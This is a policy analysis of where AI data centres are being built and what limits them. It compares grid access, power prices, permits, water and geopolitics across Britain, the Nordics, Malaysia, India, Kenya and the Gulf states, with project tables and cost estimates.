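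Orru attributes Microsoft's exit from Nscale's U.K. data-centre deal to problems with the power supply (*Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues*). Microsoft said only that the decision concerned a single site and that its partnership with Nscale continued.

Loughton also shows a weakness in the Carnegie model, in which a three-year delay would cut a site's value by about 16 percent. At Loughton, the owner lost its only publicly announced customer. Smaller companies that build for one large tenant run this risk, but Google and Amazon mostly do not because they build for themselves.

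Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord, Norway, south of Narvik, is six months behind schedule, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running in October 2026. A transformer fire destroyed electrical equipment in December 2025 and the cooling system leaked, but ServerNews' sources say neither caused much delay, because temporary generators kept the cooling running and workers fixed the leaks within weeks. Slow construction and restrictions by the local authorities, which the same sources also mention, are therefore likelier causes.

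### What governments offer developers

The Nordic countries attract developers with cheap power and cold air. Nscale has secured electricity at Narvik for 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against a European average of about 10, according to Infobae's summary of TIME reporting, *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026). Epoch AI gives 4 to 5 cents. A saving of 6.5 cents would save a 100 MW site running around the clock about $57 million a year. On the Carnegie model's American figures, that is worth around $380 million over the site's life, or as much as opening eight months sooner.

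By March 2026 developers were building or preparing more than 50 data centres across the Nordic region, according to Kritik Bakis' *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026). One is on the site of a former paper mill in Borlänge, Sweden, where EcoDataCenter broke ground in September 2025.

France has picked out turnkey sites, which are supposed to be ready for large AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention them as an example of policies that help some countries build within two to three years. There are too few French projects yet to tell how much time the sites save.

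Britain has designated AI Growth Zones, where the government promises quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. The Loughton project suggests that help with grid connections matters more. The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council's chief executive urging approval, and officials cited his letter when they signed off. The council gave permission within months, but the building still had no electricity. More than 300 British data centres are waiting for a grid connection, according to TechRadar.

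Satellite images suggest that almost two-thirds of the British capacity due in 2027 and 2028 had no construction under way in November 2026, compared with just over a third in the Nordic countries, according to Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom*. If construction takes about eighteen months, as it did in Norway, some of those British projects could still open in 2028, provided the grid is ready.

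Britain, Germany and Denmark have tightened their grid connection rules since 2025, and grid operators across Europe are replacing first-come, first-served queues with rules that favour projects able to show progress. This should clear out speculative applications, but it may also hurt small developers that need a tenant to show progress and cannot sign one without a connection date.

The European Union's programme has moved most slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, large computing clusters that it plans to support across the bloc. Stargate Abilene received its first chips that month and was operating by December, when the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission later delayed the call again, and construction had not begun on any Gigafactory by June 2026.

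### Norway limits new connections

Norway was one of the easiest places in Europe to find power, but developers have requested about 34 GW for data centres, more than the country's peak demand of about 25 GW. Only 0.8 GW of data centres are connected, and another 4.2 GW is reserved. The rest is in the queue or at the enquiry stage.

Norway's national grid operator, Statnett, stopped granting new reservations of grid capacity to data centres on 9 November 2026. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026), citing Statnett's press release, says the pause will end by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Rystad Energy expects it to last at least until August. About half of the queue had asked to receive power by the end of 2028, which Rystad Energy considers out of reach.

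The Norwegian government also plans a licensing scheme. It will favour data centres that serve defence, the police, health services and other critical infrastructure, and will restrict global cloud companies' access to land and electricity, according to The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). New data centres may have to pay for the grid work they cause, or build gas plants with carbon capture. Such plants take a long time to build, so they would not help operators who want to open soon.

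This shows that predictable law gives developers only partial protection. Existing connections are unaffected, and projects with reserved capacity keep their place, although they still need technical approval before they connect. Companies still in the queue have no such protection. In September Nscale was waiting for 1 GW on the Helgeland coast and 140 MW at another site, and both requests are now on hold unless it obtained reservations in the following two months.

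Norway's cheap power may not last either. In a dry year the country could become a net importer of electricity, and Rystad Energy estimates that winter prices could then reach about €290 per megawatt-hour. Nscale's contracts should protect Narvik while they run, but a company that arrives later could pay much more.

Finland may face the same choice. Its grid operator, Fingrid, is processing connection requests for about 24 GW, most of them from data centres, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft and TikTok Drive Finland's AI Data Center Surge*. That is about fifteen times the output of the Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor. Fingrid plans to strengthen the grid in southern Finland between 2027 and 2029. Finland's high place in the Carnegie ranking depends on quick grid connections, so it would lose that place if it imposed a pause like Norway's.

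### Local consent and foreign control

Local politics can slow a project in any democracy, and projects sometimes move faster with less local consent. In Narvik, councillors knew only that an extraordinary meeting concerned an industrial venture. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and return all the papers afterwards, according to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025). Loughton's town council openly objected to a project over local power and water supplies, but lost. Opponents who lose locally can still win nationally. Norway's licensing scheme, for example, responds to worries about electricity prices that extend well beyond Narvik.

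The effect of regulating training is harder to judge. When OpenAI blamed Britain's regulatory environment, it could have meant planning, privacy or copyright. Privacy and copyright rules affect training most, because it uses huge amounts of text and images that other people made. A company that wants to avoid European limits can train its models in Texas and serve European customers from a European site, though those customers' data would still fall under the EU's privacy law. These rules therefore affect which work goes to Europe more than whether a data centre is built there.

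Much of Europe's cloud and AI industry depends on American hyperscalers, and European leaders increasingly see that as a political and economic risk, according to *The New AI Corridor*, a market overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis. They want more computing power under European control. Hosting an American company's data centre brings jobs and tax revenue but does not give them that control.

Nscale's experience shows how hard it is to achieve sovereignty in computing. It calls itself Britain's "sovereign" data-centre provider, but Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of its contracts, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. It also depends on Nvidia for its chips. The British government could not stop Microsoft from leaving the Loughton project, which ministers had promoted as the country's largest AI supercomputer.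 Microsoft's departure left the project with no announced user.

France has taken money from the Emirati fund MGX, its partner in a $30 billion joint venture. That sum would pay for 500 MW at the Carnegie model's cost of about $6 billion per 100 MW, or nearly 800 MW at Epoch AI's estimate for Narvik of $3.5 billion for 92 MW. This is large by European standards, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale plans to match, at best, what American companies built years earlier.

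The Emirati investor gets a share of the returns and perhaps a say in who uses the chips. French courts, inspectors and grid officials keep more authority over the site than they would have over a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The UAE gets an AI investment that Iranian drones cannot reach. But having an Emirati investor does little to reduce France's dependence on American technology, because the chips will almost certainly be designed by Nvidia or another American company.

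### Israel: an ally within missile range

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030, according to *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. At Loughton's ratio of chips to power, they would need more than 400 MW. Rubin chips probably need more power each, so the total could be considerably higher. If the partners carry out the plan, Israel will have several times the combined AI capacity now running at Øvrebø, Glomfjord and Melbourne.

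Israel was at war with Iran nine months before the announcement. Trust between governments helps a company get chips into a country and keep its rivals' spies out, but it does not protect the company's data centres from missiles.

The Carnegie paper does not model Israel, but its prolonged-war scenario cut the value of the Emirati site by about a tenth. The same conditions in Israel would have a roughly similar effect, though Israeli insurance premiums could be higher or lower. Nvidia's partners have presumably taken this into account. Their plan runs to 2030, so they can still slow it down or cancel it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in Britain, which was not at war.

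## Project records: India, Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America

Full grids in Britain and Norway may push developers towards other countries. Singapore had the same problem earlier, and the demand it could not meet made the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre market. In India, Google has started work on a site that would be its largest outside the United States. Chinese investors are backing projects in Indonesia and Kenya.

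| Place | Builder or funder | Size | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia (whole state) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and others | 0.9 to 1.6 GW, depending on the count | Operating; plans would bring the total to 7 GW |
| Iskandar Puteri, Johor | ZDATA (Chinese) | 300 MW | Under construction in March |
| Selangor, Malaysia | DayOne (Singaporean) | Up to 1.5 GW of on-site power | Preliminary agreement in August |
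| Visakhapatnam, India | Google, with Adani | 1 GW | Under construction; first phase due in 2028 |
| Mumbai, India | Colt | 100 MW | Open |
| Batam, Indonesia | Range IDC (Chinese) | $5 billion | Investment committed |
| Near Nairobi, Kenya | Chinese funders | 5,000-acre technology district | Under construction |

### Why Johor grew so fast

Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 because they were straining its land, water and electricity. It resumed in 2022 under strict efficiency rules, but by then developers had moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Johor offered them lower electricity tariffs, plenty of land and quicker permits, according to *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (Cornell, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Customers in Singapore were still close by. Johor gained about $35 billion from the overflow, according to Khaleej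 Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this capacity is running. Cornell reports growth from 10 MW in 2021 to 1.6 GW by early 2026. The property consultancy JLL, cited in Khaleej Times, expects planned projects to bring Johor to 7 GW, eight times its current level, which implies just under 900 MW now. Electricity use is lower still, at 710 MW for all of Malaysia's data centres in 2025, up from 405 MW in 2024, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027*. The larger figures probably include halls that are ready but not yet full. Some of the sites also run ordinary cloud services, so none of these figures measures AI computing alone.

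### What Johor's grid can bear

Grid connections are scarcer than power stations. Johor rejected up to 30 percent of new data-centre applications in 2025, according to an industry guide cited in The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. Developers' schedules did not match the utility's, it was unclear who was responsible for building substations, and planning problems were discovered late.

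The research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average of 3.4 GW, about half of what developers have planned. The data centres would still use 18 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply, up from 6 percent in 2026, and more than 90 percent of the extra power BMI expects the peninsula to generate. The state utility, Tenaga Nasional, plans to spend 43 billion ringgit (about $10.5 billion) on the grid. Major grid projects take five to ten years, so most that start now will finish in 2031 or later.

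Malaysia could also run short of generating capacity. It needs another 9 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2032, but no new gas plant will open in 2026 or 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar*. In one hot week in August, cooling pushed data centres' share of national power use to 9.3 percent, compared with an average of 7 percent for the year.

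In February 2026 Malaysia's energy ministry projected that the grid could meet data centres' demand for two years. Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reported that Malaysians received another two-year assurance at the end of November. Supply seems to be keeping up with demand without getting ahead of it, and neither assurance covers a developer whose site will open in 2029.

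Malaysia's official forecasts of long-term data-centre demand conflict. CNA reports that the energy ministry projected demand of up to 12.9 GW in 2030 and 20.9 GW in 2040. In November the same ministry forecast that data centres would account for 21 percent of a national demand of 49.8 GW in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). That is about 10 GW, or about half the maximum projected for 2040. The higher forecast may include all the power developers have requested, while the lower one may include only what the ministry expects them to use.

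The difference matters because somebody has to pay for the power stations and lines. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports that some operators make only short commitments, which makes those costs harder to recover. If Malaysia builds for 20 GW and operators use 10 GW, its other electricity customers could have to pay for the unused capacity.

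Malaysia has begun to shift this risk onto developers. BMI says new data centres must show they have their own power and water before connecting to the grid, and the government plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, and Tenaga Nasional's generation arm are studying up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation in the state of Selangor, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*.

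### What its water supply can bear

Data centres take little of Johor's water so far. The state approved 21.3 million litres a day for the 19 in operation, about 1 percent of its treated water, after requests for 73 million, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. Berita Harian's *Kerajaan M’sia perkukuh kapasiti sumber air Johor sokong pertumbuhan pusat data* reported in June that they also use 12 million litres a day of reclaimed water for cooling.

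If data centre capacity and water use both grew eightfold, data centres would need about 170 million litres of treated water a day, or 8 percent of today's output. Two treatment works already under way will add 210 million litres a day, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*. That would be enough for the data centres, but Johor's homes and factories will also need more water. Better cooling would reduce the data centres' demand. Nine of the 19 sites already use water-saving methods, and Johor no longer approves the designs that use the most water, which officials say can use 50 million litres a day.

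Residents have blamed data centres for falling water levels in Johor's dams. The state government blames drought and El Niño, and points out that the six affected dams do not supply the 19 sites. That answers the complaint about the dams, but it means all 19 get their treated water from the Johor River. Pollution in that river disrupted supplies to almost 800,000 people in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. Another spill could leave the data centres and their neighbours competing for the same water.

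### India: Google's site and Colt's

Google announced its data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city on India's east coast, in October 2025 and had broken ground by August 2026, according to *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026). It is building the hub with the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate. The first phase is due in 2028, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). That is at least 27 months after the announcement, which fits the Carnegie estimate of two to three years for India.

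The hub's advertised size is 1 GW, but Google plans to spend only $15 billion on it over five years. At the Carnegie model's cost of about $6 billion per 100 MW, including chips, that would buy about 250 MW. At Epoch AI's lower cost estimate for Narvik, it would buy about 400 MW. Google designs its own chips and may pay less for them, but the $15 billion probably won't pay for the full gigawatt, which is more likely what the site could eventually hold.

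Google is spending its own money to deal with India's transmission delays. According to Jacob, in *Google deepens Andhra AI push with hardware assembly, energy projects*, it has promised to fund all the dedicated transmission lines for the hub and to add clean generating capacity to the local grid. It will also pay for batteries to steady the grid. Few smaller developers could afford to do the same.

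Colt's 100 MW site in Mumbai opened six years after the company bought the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast this with Stargate Abilene, where OpenAI had 147 MW running in thirteen months. The comparison is unfair to India, because Colt's six years include the early permits and planning that the paper leaves out of its other timelines. A company without land in India still has to allow time for that early work.

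### India's tax holiday

In February 2026 the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. Das and Aryan (2026) describe two limits in *Budget 2026*. The company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. A data centre in the same corporate group as the cloud company must still pay Indian tax on its profit, and the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15 percent of its costs (a "safe harbour"). A Google subsidiary with costs of $100 million a year would therefore pay Indian tax on $15 million, however much Google earned from the chips.

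A bill that was before parliament in August would make the tax holiday easier to use. Foreign companies and data centres would no longer need individual government notifications, and leased sites would qualify, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Union Budget 2026-27* reports that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein doubt the holiday will have much effect. They think companies may use it only for training, because customers elsewhere would notice the delay in inference. They also say the US CLOUD Act could keep sensitive sectors out of Indian data centres. Neither objection is very strong. Chatbot users would hardly notice the delay, and the CLOUD Act applies to American companies wherever their servers are, so it is no reason to prefer another foreign host.

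India's own market is a bigger attraction. The country accounts for 20 percent of the world's data but less than 6 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to Cornell. The tax holiday adds demand from abroad, so one site can serve both Indian and foreign customers. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, also plans a supercomputer in India. Heyes attributes the plan to compatible rules and trust between the Indian and Emirati governments.

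### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Some of the region's data-centre growth has moved to Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore. The Chinese company Range IDC has committed $5 billion to a data centre there, its first outside mainland China, according to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*. The sum is only a rough guide to the site's size, because at the Carnegie model's costs it would buy about 80 MW with chips, or about 400 MW of buildings and electrical equipment without them.

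Thailand could gain from Malaysia's tighter rules. According to Malay Mail's *Malaysia sees no data centre delays despite Johor’s water‑supply pause, says Miti* (2026), the Malaysian investment ministry said that by January 2026 no investor had postponed a project or threatened to leave because of water shortages. But by July, an analyst at the property firm Savills was seeing more enquiries about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses in the south. An analyst at Macquarie told The Business Times that the market near Bangkok was growing faster than Johor's, though from a smaller base.

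In Brazil, part of the demand comes from local banks and telecom companies, which rent space in shared data centres to save capital and comply with data-sovereignty rules. These sites usually have 5 to 20 MW of capacity, according to Cornell. The coast has good cable connections, but a shortage of long-distance fibre limits development inland, even where energy is plentiful.

### Kenya: American and Chinese backing

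Chinese companies have built data centres in Kenya. The country is also building a 5,000-acre "technopolis" outside Nairobi with Chinese funding, GZERO Media reports. That area covers a whole technology district, so it is a poor guide to the district's computing capacity.

The Carnegie paper's example of an American-backed site is a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. Chinese and American backing differ more in who pays than in how much control Kenya gets. Chinese funds help to build a district that Kenya is developing, while Microsoft would own and run a commercial data centre, but both would use foreign chips.

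Kenya's grid would limit either kind of project. Demand in Nairobi is growing faster than the network, according to Cornell. Meanwhile, East African hydroelectric and geothermal plants often produce more than local customers need in quieter seasons and cannot send the surplus elsewhere. A large site would do better near those plants than near users in Nairobi. In South Africa, the American company Equinix dealt with a weak grid by starting small. It opened its first Johannesburg data centre in 2024 with its own generators and adds capacity as customers arrive.

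### Does cheap energy attract AI data centres?

Wear on chips and servers costs an AI data centre about seven times as much per year as electricity, according to a New Street Research estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Cornell gives energy a larger role in a paper supported by the Turkish energy company Çalık Enerji. His best argument is about stranded power, which producers cannot sell because it is too far from customers. Solar farms in North Africa could produce power for less than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 7.5 cents the Carnegie model assumes for the United States.

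For a 100 MW site, that would save about $39 million a year, worth around $260 million over the site's life. But firms in low- and middle-income countries have ten to fifteen power cuts a month, and solar farms produce nothing at night. Cornell estimates that backup systems add 10 to 20 percent to project costs. Even if that applied only to the site's cost without chips, roughly $1.2 billion, backup would cost $120 million to $240 million, about half to nearly all of the lifetime saving.

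Permits are also a problem, taking 18 to 36 months in the least developed markets and 6 to 12 months in the most mature ones. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs $543 million, about twice what the cheap power saves. Low power prices also may not last, because industrial electricity prices in several Southeast Asian countries moved by as much as 40 percent a year between 2021 and 2023. A permanent 40 percent increase would cost the model's American site about $175 million, roughly as much as a three-month delay.

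Spare power and speed explain Johor's data-centre growth better than low prices do. Tenaga Nasional upgraded lines to supply several campuses of about 100 MW each while Singapore was approving no new data centres. Malaysia also has its own gas, so it could keep increasing gas-fired generation in 2026 when the war with Iran disrupted its neighbours' imports. Data-residency law cannot explain much of the growth, because a server in Johor does not satisfy a rule that data must stay in Singapore.

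In India, local demand and data-residency law matter more than cheap energy. But Google also got discounted land from the state of Andhra Pradesh and ten years of cheaper water and electricity, according to UA.News' *Google and Adani build $15 billion AI hub in India*. Cheap energy may affect the choice of site within a country, where national taxes, data laws and customers are the same, more than the choice between countries.

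Electricity prices matter more for data centres that aren't built for AI, because ordinary servers cost much less than AI chips and electricity is therefore a larger share of their owners' costs. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in February that the government had stopped new applications for data centres unrelated to AI, which he described as "built merely to take advantage of cheaper water and energy costs", according to WaterTechOnline's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits*.

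### What hosts gain and pay

The Andhra Pradesh government expects Google's hub to provide 4,000 construction jobs a year and up to 150,000 indirect jobs in technology. Opponents expect only hundreds of permanent jobs at the data centres, many of them in maintenance. The indirect jobs depend on other technology companies following Google, which is far from certain. In Johor, DayOne employs 750 people, 432 of them from the state, and pays at least 4,000 ringgit a month (almost $1,000). It aims to employ 1,600 by 2028, according to Berita Harian's *Syarikat pusat data guna air Sungai Tebrau untuk penyejukan*.

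Selangor wants data centres to benefit local firms as well as create jobs. Earlier projects did little for those firms, so the state requires 30 percent local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

A farmer near Visakhapatnam sold an acre for 1.7 million rupees and lost his livelihood. At that price, all of the hub's 600 acres would cost about a thousandth of Google's $15 billion investment, so paying farmers several times as much would have hardly affected the project's finances.

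Electricity is usually a heavier burden on the host than water. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. Some data centres sign electricity purchase agreements of up to twenty years, which can offset some of that burden by helping new solar and wind farms to borrow.

Data centres also harm nearby residents in ways that tariffs don't cover. In February 2026 residents of Iskandar Puteri protested against ZDATA's data centre, in what Khaleej Times describes as the first demonstrations of their kind in Malaysia. About 20,000 people live near the construction site. In CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, one of them says the dust gave his daughter breathing difficulties, but he still supports the state's efforts to attract data centres because his children may one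 day work in one.

### Risks for investors

Investors in Malaysia have to satisfy both federal and state governments, which do not always agree. A federal minister told parliament in October that states sometimes approve data centres without considering the available water (Alhadjri 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Johor complains that the federal government is late with the master plan for the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone, which it planned to publish in March 2026 and had not published by late November (The Straits Times, *Johor won’t sacrifice people’s well-being for data centre investments*).

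Incentives also depend on future governments keeping them. India's tax holiday would run through at least four general elections, and Google's discounts in Andhra Pradesh through at least one state election. In Selangor, the opposition Socialist Party has already criticised a $428 million project for putting corporations ahead of communities. Land disputes have been less of an obstacle for Google so far, since a lawsuit in August failed to stop work at Visakhapatnam.

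Currency is a less obvious risk. A fall in the ringgit or the rupee makes imported fuel more expensive, which can raise electricity prices. It also hurts a company that pays for its chips in dollars but charges local customers in local currency. Training and research for the company's own use carry less of this risk because they don't depend on local customers.

### Why some hosts welcome both sides

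Johor has taken investment from the American companies Amazon and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ZDATA. Accepting both brings in more capital, gives landowners and utilities more customers, and keeps the host from depending on one supplier. The US government promotes American AI systems abroad through its American AI Exports Program. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told GZERO Media that countries which adopt these systems find it harder to switch to Chinese ones later. China is pursuing a similar strategy by financing digital infrastructure.

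Malaysia's arrangement works as long as the United States keeps supplying it with chips while Chinese companies are also building there. American officials worry about Chinese firms using advanced chips in Southeast Asia, and the United States added a licence requirement in November 2026. If licences become scarce, Malaysia could have new power lines and too few customers, because its demand forecasts assume that the chips will arrive.

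## Project records and site visits: the Gulf states

Like Malaysia, the Gulf states are building data centres for chips that they can import only with US approval, but they have the money to wait longer for them. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute).

The Middle East has built only about 1 GW of data-centre capacity so far, less than xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. At the end of 2024, most of the Gulf's share was for ordinary cloud services. Developers are building another 2.2 GW and planning 12 GW more, according to JLL figures that the business newsletter EnterpriseAM cited in October 2026.

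### What the Gulf offers

In Abu Dhabi, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. This co-ordination is harder for competitors to copy than cheap energy, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The UAE's nuclear programme is the best evidence for this. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, whose researchers visited in October 2024, reports that the country built four reactors at Barakah in just under twelve years, while the two newest American reactors, with about two-fifths of the capacity, took fourteen. But Alexander warns that relying on a few officials and royals for decisions can lead to wasted money and sudden changes of policy.

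The UAE also has plenty of builders. About 1.5 million of its 10 million people work in construction, according to Interconnected's *AI in the United Arab Emirates*, a newsletter post by a former Obama administration official. Much of this workforce is foreign, so the government can issue visas to bring in more workers for a big project. In a long war, though, foreign workers might leave or refuse to come.

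Undersea cables link the Gulf to Europe, Africa and Asia, and data takes less than 30 milliseconds to travel between the UAE and the big cities of India and Pakistan. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says a planned campus in Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population. The cables make that possible, but data-residency laws would prevent the campus from doing some of the work.

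### How much power there is

The six Gulf monarchies generated 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. That is about two-fifths of India's output. Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW campus, and Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, wants 6.6 GW by 2034. At full power, the two would use about 100 terawatt-hours a year, or 13 percent of the region's 2023 output. The link between the Gulf's national grids carries at most 1.2 GW, so neighbours could share only a little power.

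The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and data centres used 3 of those, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The National. One gigawatt of AI chips running all year would use almost three times as much as those data centres. The full 5 GW campus would raise national demand by a quarter.

CSIS expected a comfortable surplus, based on a 2024 PwC forecast that the UAE could generate 5.4 GW more than it consumed in 2030, averaged over the year. But the same forecast put average consumption in 2025 at 18.3 GW, or about 160 terawatt-hours, and Wood Mackenzie's figure is 8 percent higher, though the two firms may define consumption differently. Even if PwC's surplus is right, the campus would use nearly all of it, and the surplus would be below its annual average on summer afternoons, when air conditioning leaves the least to spare.

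The UAE therefore has to build new power plants. Two state companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra for data centres, with $980 million of financing. Ewec and the renewable energy company Masdar are spending $6.1 billion on 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which together should deliver a steady 1 GW from 2027.

The solar project costs six times as much to build as the gas plant but needs no fuel. Spread over 25 years at the Carnegie model's 6 percent discount rate, its construction cost comes to about 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour before maintenance and replacement batteries, compared with 7.5 cents for grid power in the United States. Round-the-clock solar power is therefore affordable in the Gulf.

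Wood Mackenzie notes that the UAE does not yet allow corporate power purchase agreements, so a company with clean-energy targets cannot buy electricity directly from a solar farm. Utilities buy renewable power through auctions instead.

Heat barely lowers a site's value in the Carnegie model. Water could be a bigger constraint, because the Gulf gets much of its fresh water from desalination, which uses energy. A site that cools its chips by evaporating water adds to the demand for desalinated water, while one that recirculates its water needs more electricity.

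### What is being built

| Project | Planned size | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | Two buildings enclosed by August 2026, handover due by the end of the year |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | Epoch AI expects completion by January 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | On paper |
| Microsoft sites in the UAE | 160 MW | Two 30 MW sites planned for 2025 and a 100 MW site for 2026 |
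| Humain and Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | 84 MW | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group, leads the campus. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The campus was to cover about 26 square kilometres, but since Iran's attacks, officials have been considering several smaller sites for the later phases.

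The cost estimate for the first phase has risen by half. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave a figure of more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in spring 2025 (Cabral 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Cabral applies the figure to the whole 5 GW development. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, applies it to the 1 GW first phase, which is much more plausible.

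Even for 1 GW, $30 billion looks low. The Carnegie model implies about $60 billion, and Epoch AI's estimate for Narvik implies $38 billion. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has put the cost of a gigawatt at $45 billion, including the energy supply. The $30 billion may exclude some of the chips, perhaps because the companies using them would pay for them separately.

Khazna's construction figures should also be treated with caution. The company's 100 MW site for Microsoft in the emirate of Ajman would reportedly cost $272 million to build, about a quarter of the usual price. But Khazna's chief executive has said that a group of its new data centres would cost $8 million to $12 million per megawatt on average. At that rate, the Ajman site would cost around $1 billion, about as much as a comparable American site. The $272 million figure may cover only part of the work.

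### How far the campus has got

By August 2026 Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings, put equipment on their roofs and begun installation inside. Greg Jasmin, its chief commercial officer, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the war had caused no delivery delays because the company had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on site. He expected Khazna to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year.

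The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* and officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promise a higher figure of 500 MW in 2026. That would take five buildings of the size Jasmin described. The officials may be counting grid capacity or other buildings on the campus, but 200 MW is better supported.

Nearly all the progress reports come from people with a stake in the project. In late October, The National still found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed. Satellite images could confirm that the buildings and cooling equipment are in place, but only the operator's records would show how many chips are running.

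If the first 200 MW opens in December 2026, it will have taken nineteen months from the announcement, three fewer than the Carnegie estimate for the UAE. The project is slightly slower than this comparison suggests, because builders had already broken ground when the two governments announced the campus, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

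### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025. Humain first planned for 500 MW of Nvidia chips and 500 MW of AMD chips over five years, and later set a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre with Humain for xAI.

The plans with dates are much smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed to install about 27,000 chips using up to 84 MW, starting in the last quarter of the year, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Larger installations would follow from mid-2027. At the same ratio of chips to power, the 600,000 chips in the purchase Humain announced in 2025 would need about 1.9 GW, which roughly matches its target for 2030. The 27,000 chips are less than 5 percent of that purchase.

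Qatar started later, and its sovereign wealth fund launched Qai, a national AI infrastructure company, only in December 2025. At the end of 2024 Qatar had about a tenth of the Gulf's data-centre capacity. According to the Wall Street Journal report on Israel's chips, Israel and Qatar could together receive up to 500,000 chips. More than 200,000 are planned for Israel, so Qatar could receive almost 300,000 at most. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, these would need around 900 MW, nearly as much as the whole Middle East has today.

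### Chips promised and chips delivered

The May 2025 agreement reportedly gave the UAE a quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Patel and colleagues write that G42 would keep 20 percent and American companies would get the rest. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, a year's worth of chips would need more than 1.5 GW, so the campus would fill up in just over three years if the chips arrived on schedule.

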